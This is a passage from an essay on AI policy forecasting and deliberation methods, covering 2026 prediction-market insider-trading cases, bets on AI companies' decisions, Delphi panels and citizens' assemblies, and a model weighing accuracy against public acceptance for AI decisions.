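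Hanson later had independent raters score 396 press pieces on the affair. According to *Terrorism Betting Markets*, an essay on the Bet On It blog, daily media were the most hostile and slower publications more favourable. Hanson reads this as a sign that better-informed writers liked the idea. But he had helped design the market, and the pattern could also arise because critics stop writing about a project once it has ended, while its defenders continue. The more considered articles came too late to affect the decision, which took one day.

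### Insider trading cases in 2026

Commercial prediction markets have since grown large enough to attract people with inside information. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier who had helped plan and carry out the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that he staked about 33,000 dollars on Polymarket, a site where people trade through pseudonymous accounts, and made about 410,000 dollars. Prosecutors say he then asked the site to delete his account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email.

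Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argue that he was gambling, not trading a regulated financial contract, and that no identifiable victim lost money (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). The judge seemed unconvinced at a hearing in October and said the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of classified information. She set the trial for 7 December. According to Good Morning America, it would be the first American trial for insider trading on a prediction market.

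Prosecutors have also charged a Google security engineer who allegedly made more than $1 million by betting on what people were searching for (ABC News, *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information*, 2026). In September he asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing, like Van Dyke, that he was only gambling (Wired report quoted in Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). The same month, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) described a third case, involving an accounting firm.

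These may be a small part of the problem. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined all of Polymarket's settled markets and found that long shots in military markets won 52 per cent of the time. Long shots should win much less than half the time. GZERO Media's *The case against political prediction markets* cites a study of more than 93,000 markets in which suspicious trades had a win rate of 69.9 per cent. Figures like that depend on which trades the analysts count as suspicious, and they can't show what any one trader knew.

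The exchanges do much of the policing themselves. Kalshi fined a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000 and suspended him for two years after he bet about $4,000 on his employer's videos with near-perfect success, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). In October, Kalshi was examining some small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary (Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026)). Polymarket published stricter rules in March that forbid trading on stolen secrets or illegal tips, and betting by anyone who can influence the result (Fortune (2026)). An exchange that earns a fee on every trade has mixed motives for enforcing such rules, because it also earns fees from suspicious trades.

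### Bets on AI companies' decisions

AI companies' plans are an obvious target for insider trading, because anyone who learns a release date early can profit by betting on it. OpenAI has fired an employee over prediction-market trades, the first such dismissal confirmed at a large technology company, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, including bets on when OpenAI would release GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Gizmodo adds that in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in total on the launch date. Some of those traders may have acted on a leak or a rumour without working at OpenAI.

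A few people can also decide the outcome of some of these bets. In October 2026 Polymarket advertised a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors that the figure was too high to ignore. Anthropic's leaders could settle that question themselves, while anyone else was largely guessing at their intentions.

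Markets like these are often small enough for one person to move. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, the company disabled both for all customers, according to a Kalshi page promoting its own market on when access would return. A Polymarket contract on whether American customers would have Fable 5 back by 30 June was priced at 41 cents. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?*, a page that tracks such prices, showed only about 5,800 dollars of visible orders and 40 dollars of trading in a day. One person with a few thousand dollars could have made it look as if traders expected the government to give way, or to hold firm.

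Defenders of markets reply that if someone pushes a price away from the truth, better-informed traders can profit by pushing it back. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) mathematically models a manipulator who wants the price to be near some target that the other traders don't know. In the model, the target has no effect on the price on average. Greater uncertainty about the target can even make prices more accurate, because correcting the manipulator becomes more profitable, which gives traders more reason to study the question. Laboratory attempts at manipulation have also mostly failed.

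The argument holds only if some traders can find out the truth and notice the opportunity. A market with 40 dollars of trading a day may have no such traders. The model also does not cover a trader who changes the event itself.

### What insiders do to a price

Insiders' information makes the market price more accurate but gives them an unfair advantage over other traders. If a contract stands at 20 cents and someone who knows that the event will happen bids it up to 80, the squared error of the price falls from 0.64 to 0.04. Brian Armstrong, who runs the trading company Coinbase, has said that if the aim is prediction, "you actually want insider trading", and gave the example of an admiral on a ship in the Suez Canal (Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Betting the (White) House*).

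The insider's winnings come from the other traders, however, and GZERO Media argues that they will eventually leave. A simple model shows how. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the government will restrict a certain AI model, and everyone knows that one trader in five is an insider. Insiders always bet correctly, while the others are equally likely to buy or sell. If the restriction is coming, 60 per cent of orders will be purchases (20 per cent from insiders, plus half of the remaining 80). If it isn't, only 40 per cent will be. When a buyer appears, the chance of a restriction is therefore

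(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.27.

Anyone who sells for less than 27 cents should expect to lose money. By the same reasoning, nobody should pay a seller more than 14 cents.

| Share of traders who are insiders | Lowest safe selling price | Highest safe buying price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| One in five | 27 cents | 14 cents |
| Half | 43 cents | 8 cents |

An ordinary trader can buy a contract and sell it again without loss if there are no insiders, but loses 35 cents on the same round trip if half the traders are insiders. Insiders' orders do carry information, so the price quickly becomes more accurate while people keep trading. But if ordinary traders give up, the insiders have nobody to profit from, and the market loses people who might have corrected other mistakes.

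Insiders' information may also come too late to help anyone plan. One Polymarket account placed its first bet on the American and Israeli strikes on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price was still 17 cents. Insiders have a strong incentive to trade late and quietly because they want to buy at a low price.

A government needs insiders' bets less than the public does, because it can order its own staff to report what they know and pass a law requiring AI companies to disclose their test results and release plans. It would then learn the facts earlier than it would from a market, and it could question whoever supplied them.

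### Officials who could win their bets

Betting becomes more dangerous when the bettor can affect the result. Suppose an official will decide whether to restrict an AI model this year, and a contract that pays 1 dollar if the restriction is approved costs 20 cents. She can buy 10,000 contracts for 2,000 dollars, and if she then approves the restriction, she makes 8,000 dollars. She might have approved it anyway on good evidence, but the company she restricted would have no reason to believe that.

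The article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review considers it unlikely that a bet would determine whether a military operation goes ahead, but warns of subtler effects, such as a preference for options that clearly settle the contract. It found no public evidence that officials had bet on their own decisions, but notes that the public would be unlikely to find out. The soldier's case comes close because he allegedly bet on an operation he took part in, but prosecutors accuse him of misusing secrets, not of changing the operation.

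Changing the record of an event is often easier than changing the event itself. The Roosevelt Institute's *How Prediction Markets Are Shaping Real-World Events and Eroding Public Trust* (2026) describes several such cases. A staff member at the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, allegedly changed a map to show that Russia had taken a Ukrainian town just before a bet on its capture closed. Polymarket users threatened the journalist Emanuel Fabian to make him revise his report of a missile attack, but he refused. French authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with weather sensors so that a trader could turn 119 dollars into 21,398.

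A market on AI-assisted attacks would have the same weakness. Someone would have to decide whether AI had contributed to an attack and how much damage the attack had done. Every trader would gain or lose money depending on that decision, and a hospital that had been attacked might come under pressure to raise or lower its damage estimate.

On 30 April 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the charges against Van Dyke, the US Senate voted unanimously to ban its members from prediction markets (Jalonick (2026), *Senate bans members and staff from betting in prediction markets*). The ban took effect immediately and also covers the Senate's officers and staff (Office of Senator Bernie Moreno (2026), *Moreno Resolution Banning Senators from Using Prediction Markets Passes Unanimously*). It does not apply to the House of Representatives, the military or government departments, where most people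 with operational secrets work.

The public seems to want more. *Coming to an election near you* (Motta and Ralston, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults in which nearly 70 per cent supported barring government officials from trading on prediction markets, and another 20 per cent preferred to bar only officials with inside information. The survey came before the soldier's indictment, so the indictment can't explain the result, although the press had already reported suspicious bets on Maduro's capture. Motta and Ralston asked about officials' trading, not about whether governments should take advice from market prices, and people may object only to the first.

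### Limits, disclosure, play money and closed markets

One remedy is to limit the size of each bet. If the official in the example could stake only 50 dollars, she would gain 200 dollars from approving the restriction, which is hardly worth risking her career for. But an honest analyst who spent a month studying the question could win no more than that either. Limits also fail if one person can open several accounts. The Georgetown article describes six accounts that made 1.2 million dollars from bets on the strikes on Iran and may have had a single owner. An exchange therefore needs to verify its customers' identities for a limit to work.

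Disclosure would let the public check who had traded on what. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission already need permission before trading shares. The same article recommends this rule for national security staff, along with a flat ban on trading contracts about government policy. A flat ban is easier to enforce than a ban on misusing secrets, because investigators need to prove only that an official traded, not what the official knew.

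The choice of question also matters. Ferentinos, Borsky and Guillory (2026) argue in *Why Prediction Markets Need Trust and Safety Professionals* that exchanges should assess each contract before listing it, partly because careless wording can reward harm. For example, a contract on whether a president will be "out" by a certain date may pay out if the president dies. For AI policy, a market on total national losses from cybercrime would be fairly safe, since no trader could change the total by much. A market on whether a ministry will block a particular model invites corruption and gives the ministry no useful information, since the ministry makes that decision itself.

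Trading with play money removes most of the financial motive to cheat, and nobody loses savings to an insider, though people may still cheat to improve their reputation. Dana and colleagues' experiment with 535 traders suggests that using play money need not reduce accuracy much.

A closed market goes further and admits only selected staff. Forrest Nelson, who worked on the Policy Analysis Market, wanted a closed market on terrorist attacks, with traders from the CIA, the FBI and perhaps Israeli intelligence. Only participants and observers would have known it existed, which would have avoided the public relations problem, according to Nextgov's *Is there a future for futures trading?* (2004). Hanson's group had also considered running markets inside agencies, but it ran into legal trouble over moving money between agencies and found no single agency keen to take part.

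The US intelligence community ran a closed prediction market from 2010 to 2020, in which staff with security clearances traded points instead of dollars. A 2018 study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found the market's forecasts more accurate than those in written intelligence reports. But the reports rarely gave numbers, so readers had to translate their wording into probabilities, and the psychologist David Mandel objected that these might not be what the analysts had meant. Britain launched a similar platform for officials, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Its users state probabilities and are scored for accuracy instead of trading, so no one can lose a bet to an insider.

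In a closed market, an agency can invite people because they have inside knowledge, which would count as cheating in an open market. The agency also knows who every trader is and can ask the most accurate ones to explain their reasoning. However, outsiders can't check the results. An AI regulator could partly address this by publishing the questions, final probabilities and scores once each question is settled, while keeping traders' names private. Nelson's secret market would have given the public none of this information, and its discovery might have caused a worse scandal than the one in 2003.

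### Panellists, question-writers and witnesses

Anonymity frees Delphi panellists to contradict a famous colleague, but it also lets a panellist who owns shares in an AI company argue for a lenient rule without the others knowing about the shares. Using the median gives some protection against exaggerated answers. In the nine-member panel that proposed completion rates from 5 to 90 per cent, suppose the expert who answered 40 had exaggerated and said 100. The mean would have risen from about 31 to 37, but the median would have stayed at 20. Exaggerating upwards moves the median only if the honest answer was at or below it. An expert whose honest answer was 10 but who said 100 could have raised the median to 30.

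Taking the median doesn't protect the panel from misleading arguments, which panellists circulate anonymously, or from an organiser who picks members with similar views. The MIT study, for instance, let experts nominate themselves. The organiser can keep panellists' contributions anonymous and still publish the members' names and financial interests at the start, and their individual answers, without names, at the end. Readers could then see whether the panel as a whole leaned towards the industry, but not who had said what.

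The people who write a survey's questions and those who pay for them have the most power over its results. AI Impacts asked about full automation in two ways and got dates 69 years apart. It published both, but a sponsor who wanted to calm the public could have asked only about occupations, the wording that gave the later date. Respondents would still have answered honestly, and they could not have objected to a question they never saw. The best safeguard is to publish every version of the questions, along with the funders' names, before the survey begins.

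Unlike a market price, a survey also has named researchers whom readers can press for a correction, as they did over the Forecasting Research Institute's figure for rapid AI progress.

Drawing an assembly by lot makes its members hard to corrupt in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. Lobbyists have a better chance with the organisers, who choose the speakers. The Swiss members suggested public money for EPFL after two talks by an EPFL professor, which illustrates the risk, though nothing suggests that anyone meant to sway them. Organisers could instead let a committee choose the speakers. It could include an AI company, a trade union and a civil liberties group, each allowed to name one speaker whom the others can't veto.

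Assembly members are accountable to nobody, and their assembly will have ended long before any bad results of their advice appear. If assemblies are only advisory, politicians remain responsible, but a minister can still choose organisers who are likely to lead the assembly to recommend an unpopular rule, then try to blame the assembly for it.

### Named scientific panels

When a panel publishes under its members' names, anyone who finds an error knows whom to ask. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, names its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its writers and advisers. The writers control the content, while an advisory panel nominated by some 30 governments and several international organisations comments on drafts.

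Members of the United Nations' 40-person scientific panel on AI are chosen through a more political process. Candidates apply or are nominated through an open call, the Secretary-General recommends 40, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two can come from the same country or the same institution. These rules make it hard for one government or company to dominate the panel. But a Secretary-General could still pass over candidates whom powerful member states dislike, and the public can't see those omissions as easily as the appointments.

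Being named also affects what experts are willing to write. An expert who must defend a sentence in public will check it carefully, but may also soften it to please a co-author or a future employer. An anonymous Delphi panellist can give a 30 per cent chance of disaster without embarrassment, whereas a named author may prefer to write that experts disagree. A regulator could ask a named panel to set out the evidence and an anonymous one to give numerical estimates. Identifiable people would then answer for the reasoning, and nobody would have to adjust an estimate to protect their reputation.

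The penalties for error differ too. Traders lose money automatically when they are wrong, even if they are anonymous. Panel members may lose some standing, but only if somebody checks their claims, and few people will do that for a long report full of qualified statements. If the UN panel attached probabilities to a dozen claims that events could settle within two years, its members would face a test much like the traders', and they would still have to explain their results.

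## When a less accurate method is the better choice

A government should sometimes choose a less accurate method if people are more likely to act on the method's advice and mistakes are easy to correct. When a mistake would do great harm, accuracy matters more, because wide acceptance of bad advice spreads the harm. Researchers have mostly measured small gaps in accuracy between methods, so a modest gain in acceptance can justify the loss. One careful experiment on behaviour suggests that a popular procedure can produce a gain of that size, though mainly among people who already agreed with the decision.

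### A simple model

Managers face a similar choice. Decision Making For Leaders offers a tool, based on the work of management scholar Victor Vroom, in which managers rate the importance of a decision's quality separately from the importance of other people's commitment to it. The illustrative model below combines the two in one formula, and all its numbers are invented.

Let q be the chance that a method's advice is right, and a the chance that the government adopts the advice and people obey it. Acting on right advice brings a gain B, acting on wrong advice causes a loss C, and ignoring advice changes nothing. The expected value of using the method is

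a × [q × B − (1 − q) × C].

Suppose a Delphi panel is right 80 per cent of the time, and people act on its advice half the time. A citizens' assembly is right 70 per cent of the time, and people act on its advice 75 per cent of the time. If acting on right advice does 1 unit of good (B) and acting on wrong advice does 1 unit of harm (C), the panel's expected value is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30 and the assembly's is 0.75 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.30. If acting on wrong advice does twice as much harm, the panel's expected value falls to 0.20 and the assembly's to 0.075.

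Setting the two values equal shows how much more often people would have to act on the assembly's advice to make up for its errors. The break-even ratio of the assembly's acceptance rate to the panel's is

(0.8 × B − 0.2 × C) / (0.7 × B − 0.3 × C).

The break-even ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 when C is 1, and 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 when C is 2. A ratio of 4 is possible only if people act on the panel's advice at most a quarter of the time. In the table, B is always 1, and the last column shows the break-even ratio for an assembly that is almost as accurate as the panel.

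| Loss from a mistake (C) | Panel's value | Assembly's value | Break-even ratio | Break-even ratio if the assembly is right 78% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 1.27 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 4.00 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.15 | None | 1.67 |

When C is 3, following an assembly that is right 70 per cent of the time does more harm than good. If everyone acted on its advice, the assembly's value would fall from −0.15 to −0.20. In general, advice is worth following only if q is greater than C / (B + C), which is 75 per cent here. If an assembly is less accurate than that, a government would do better to ignore its advice than to publicise it.

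Experiments comparing markets, polls and Delphi panels have mostly found small gaps in accuracy, more like the one in the last column. But hardly anyone has measured the accuracy of citizens' assemblies, so a government can't assume that the gap would be as small for an assembly.

The formula also assumes that people are equally likely to act on right and wrong advice. Publishing the reasons for the advice may help readers spot some of its errors. Suppose people acted on the assembly's advice 80 per cent of the time when it was right and 50 per cent when it was wrong. Even with C at 3, the assembly would then be worth 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.11, slightly more than the panel. A Delphi panel could gain in the same way by publishing its reasons.

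### Does acceptance change behaviour?

To use the model, a government would need to know how much a popular procedure raises the chance that people act on a decision. What people say about a procedure is a poor guide to this effect. In the online vote run by Fulay and colleagues, a 45-minute interview beforehand made participants feel 0.51 standard deviations more heard but did not significantly raise their trust in the decision or willingness to comply.

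Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, measured what people did by having 276 students at Brown University play a game for money in groups of four. In each round, students played in pairs and chose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both cheated, each earned 40. If only one cheated, the cheat earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. The computer either followed the vote or ignored it and decided at random, and students learned which had happened. The table shows how many cooperated in the next round if the fine applied.

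| How the student had voted | The group chose the fine | The computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

The last row exaggerates the effect of voting, because groups that chose the fine contained more of its supporters, who were more likely to cooperate anyway. Weighting supporters and opponents by their shares of all 276 students gives cooperation rates of about 63 per cent with a chosen fine and 50 per cent with an imposed one, a ratio of 1.25. In the model, that ratio would justify giving up two points of accuracy when C is 2 or less, but not ten points at any of the losses in the table.

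The vote made no immediate difference to how much opponents of the fine cooperated, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a fair process will win them over. Opponents whose group had chosen the fine did cooperate more for several later rounds, partly because they kept meeting more cooperative partners, but the difference did not last. Only 17 opponents faced a fine their group had chosen, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

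A citizens' assembly would probably affect the public less than the vote affected these students, because each student had a quarter of the votes and most citizens have no vote in an assembly. Evidence from policing is encouraging but gives no ratio for the model. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy*, a systematic review of efforts to police more fairly, found positive effects on every outcome it covered. All were statistically significant except the effect on legitimacy itself, which fits poorly with the theory that fair treatment works by making authority seem legitimate. In a later review, Nagin and Telep were also more sceptical about the effect on obedience.

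Holding an assembly also doesn't guarantee that the public will accept its advice. *Citizens' Assemblies* (Webb, 2025), a report for the British think tank Policy Exchange, examined assemblies whose recommendations went to a popular vote. Voters rejected the recommendation in 58 per cent of cases. The assemblies were more progressive than the public in 88 per cent of cases, and by 25 percentage points on average. A vote measures agreement, and voters can reject good advice, so these figures are evidence about a, not q, despite the question in the report's subtitle of whether assemblies are "less accurate than tossing a coin". The figures may also understate acceptance, because governments tend to hold referendums on unusually contentious questions.

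### Conditions that favour each method

| | Favours the more accurate method | Favours the more accepted method |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Large or irreversible | Small or easy to undo |
| Obedience | Inspectors can enforce the decision | Many people must cooperate by choice |
| Checking | Events will show who was right | No event can show who was right |
| Value judgement | A small part of the decision | Most of the decision |

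A government can change some of these conditions. It can limit the harm from a mistake by adopting a rule for six months, or in one region, and reviewing the results before extending it. It can also rely less on voluntary cooperation by placing duties on a few companies instead of millions of users.

If the decision is mostly a value judgement, the government may lose little by using a less accurate method, because the model applies only to the factual part. Even in that part, experts make some value judgements when they decide how much evidence is enough.

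When a decision is urgent, the better method is whichever can produce an answer in time, and that is rarely an assembly. For Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Far Beyond Pub Talk*, a reporter visited a transport assembly in Flensburg, Germany. The city wrote to 1,500 residents months in advance, and 30 of them met over four weekends in April and May 2026. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate action, yes* describes a German citizens' deliberation on climate policy that was part of a research project and took three years. Prediction markets and standing panels of forecasters can respond much faster, but only if they already exist when the question arises.

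### What the model leaves out

In the model, acceptance matters only as a way to get results. Many people think citizens should have a say in decisions that affect them even if the results are no better. A government could add a fixed amount to the assembly's value for fairness. When C is 3, the assembly is worth 0.25 less than the panel, so fairness would have to be worth at least a quarter of the gain from a right decision to close the gap. Leaving fairness out also makes manipulation look useful, because an organiser who wins acceptance by publishing only the stories of people who agree with the decision increases the value of a, and so the method's calculated value.

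Acceptance can also change as people see how a method performs. Suppose every visible mistake cuts a method's acceptance by a fifth. In ten decisions, the assembly would typically make three mistakes and the panel two. The assembly's acceptance would fall from 75 to about 38 per cent and the panel's from 50 to 32 per cent, reducing the ratio of assembly to panel acceptance from 1.5 to 1.2. Often, though, nobody can tell which of the assembly's recommendations were wrong, and it would then keep more of its advantage.

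Forecasting is easier to improve than methods that produce recommendations, because organisers can score forecasts even if ministers ignore them, whereas they can learn little about a recommendation's effects until someone carries it out. With those scores, organisers can give more weight to the people who did well, and they can also drop questions that turned out to be ambiguous. If this raised the panel's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, the break-even ratio with C at 1 would rise from 1.5 to 1.75. Choosing a less accurate method for one decision may therefore do more harm than the formula shows if it means that nobody builds a record for the next one.

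### Combining forecasts with an assembly

Officials can also give an assembly the experts' forecasts. Ideally, the combination would be as accurate as the panel and as widely accepted as the assembly, and so worth 0.45 when C is 1. But members might misread some forecasts, and some citizens might suspect that experts had steered the result. A combination with 77 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent acceptance would be worth 0.38 when C is 1 and 0.22 when C is 2, more than either method alone. When C is 3, it would be worth 0.06, less than the panel's 0.10.

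The German sociologist Ortwin Renn has worked on such combinations since the 1980s. *Public participation in decision making* (Renn, Webler and colleagues, 1993) describes a design in which interested groups supply criteria for judging the options, experts estimate what each option would do, and citizens make the final assessment. In several trials, the experts took part in a Group Delphi, which, unlike an ordinary Delphi panel, is not anonymous. Participants fill in a questionnaire in small groups, and those who disagree most with the rest defend their answers in front of everyone. The organisers then reshuffle the groups and repeat the questionnaire.

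Good technical advice can fail to settle a dispute, as an early trial showed. In 1988 Rutgers University wanted to spread sewage sludge on an experimental farm in New Jersey, and the state hoped that local people would suggest conditions for a permit. Renn, Webler and Johnson (1991), in *Public Participation in Hazard Management*, report that nine experts judged the risks negligible under the state's rules, except for lead. The participants appreciated the experts' information but rejected the project, and it did not go ahead. They worried less about health or smells than about the future of local farming, and feared that a small experiment would become a large programme. The experts may well have been right about the sludge, but their findings did not address those fears.

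This was a poor test of random selection, because the participants included the farm's neighbours and representatives of interested groups. The county had also recently decided to put a landfill nearby, which made residents distrust officials. Renn and colleagues concluded that citizen panels work best when there are several workable options and everyone would share the disadvantages roughly equally. They advise against using panels for yes-or-no questions, or for decisions that need regular adjustment, since a panel disbands after a few days.

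A later trial in Berlin went more smoothly. For *A Group Delphi on economic perspectives on climate policy measures*, Renn, Hermann and colleagues (2025) brought together 12 experts online for two mornings in May 2024. They chose economists and consumer researchers from rival schools of thought, including two who opposed government intervention and two who wanted to move beyond economic growth. Discussion narrowed some of their differences. The experts' first suggestions for a subsidy to replace fossil-fuel heating ranged from nothing to 50 per cent of the cost, but most settled on 10 to 20 per cent.

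About two weeks later, 63 randomly selected citizens discussed the same policies. Posters showed them how many experts held each view, and the organisers used recordings of the experts' debate to explain the arguments. When asked how well the experts' results had prepared them, 34 citizens answered and 29 did not. A score of 4 or 5 out of 5 came from 62.5 per cent of those who answered, or about a third of the whole assembly. The trial had no comparison group that received an ordinary briefing, and nobody checked the experts' predictions against events. It shows that the combination is practical, but not that it improves decisions or makes the public more likely to accept them.

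The same project ran a trial on food policy in Poland, where 65 citizens met over two weekends. According to RIFS (2025), the Potsdam research institute that helped to run the trial, some of the 16 Delphi experts gave talks on the first weekend, and the organisers presented the group's results on the second. Holding the Delphi first had helped the organisers find speakers from many disciplines and schools of thought. This could make it harder for organisers to steer an assembly through their choice of speakers, provided they don't pick the Delphi experts to favour one side instead.

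*The Odyssean Process* proposes a similar combination for catastrophic risks. Researchers would look for emerging problems and possible solutions, and 100 citizens would then consider their values and the main uncertainties to choose a course of action. For AI, forecasters could give such a group probabilities and their own past accuracy scores, so members could judge how much to rely on the forecasts.

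### Four decisions about AI

Suppose a health ministry wants to know when AI will be able to attack a hospital network without human help. Nobody has to obey a forecast, events will eventually settle the question, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. The ministry should therefore use the method with the best record on similar questions, such as a regularly updated poll that gives more weight to good forecasters. It should ask for the dates by which the chance reaches 10 per cent and 50 per cent, because hospitals that need two years to upgrade their systems can't wait for the later date. Acceptance matters only inside the ministry. If ministers would act on a Delphi panel's forecast 80 per cent of the time and a market's 70 per cent of the time, the ratio of the two rates is 1.14. With C at 1, that is enough to offset a two-point gap in accuracy.

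A threshold for releasing AI models is harder to set, because wrongly releasing a model is worse than wrongly holding one back. A government that wrongly holds a model back can allow its release a month later, although hospitals may miss a useful defensive tool in the meantime. It can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does ten times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. Even if advice to release is right 90 per cent of the time, following it does more harm than good on average (0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1). Suppose also that a needless delay does half as much harm as a justified delay does good. Advice to wait is then worth following even if it is right only 60 per cent of the time (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4). A rough method that people trust may therefore be good enough for delaying a release, but not for approving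 one.

Here the government should divide the work, with experts estimating the errors at each threshold and an assembly deciding how to weigh them. Since only a few companies must comply, acceptance matters mainly in parliament. Because the threshold will need regular adjustment as models and tests change, and the assembly will have disbanded, the assembly could set the weights for two years and leave the regulator to recalculate the threshold.

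The less accurate method is most likely to be the better choice for rules on AI companions for children, meaning chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Whether a 12-year-old should have an artificial friend is largely a question about childhood and parental authority. A government can lift an age limit that works badly, and it needs parents' help to enforce one at home. With C at 0.5, the assembly scores 0.41 in the model and the panel scores 0.35. Researchers should still brief the assembly on how companions affect loneliness and sleep, including where the evidence is weak.

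An assembly may do little to persuade opponents of an age limit to comply. In the experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, letting people choose a rule had no immediate effect on those who had voted against it. The families most opposed to an age limit may be the ones whose children use companions most, in which case an assembly would mainly encourage families who would have complied anyway. The government should therefore also require companies to check ages, and count how many children get round the checks. Trying the rule in a few regions first would show whether it works before it applies to the whole country.

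In a cyber emergency, a less accurate method can be the better choice just because it is faster. Suppose criminals are using an AI model to shut down hospitals. A team of specialists on call can advise within two hours and is right 70 per cent of the time, while a Delphi panel needs a day and is right 80 per cent of the time. Stopping the attack after two hours gains 0.9, but stopping it after a day gains 0.25 because most of the damage has already happened. Shutting down the wrong system loses 0.5. If officials are sure to follow the advice they get, the expected value of using the team is 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.48, and that of using the panel is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

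Acting on rough advice can be safer when an assembly has set limits in advance. For example, a shutdown that ends after 48 hours unless a minister renews it limits the harm if it was a mistake. Officials should also write down how likely they thought each explanation was and why they acted, so that reviewers can later tell bad luck from bad judgement.
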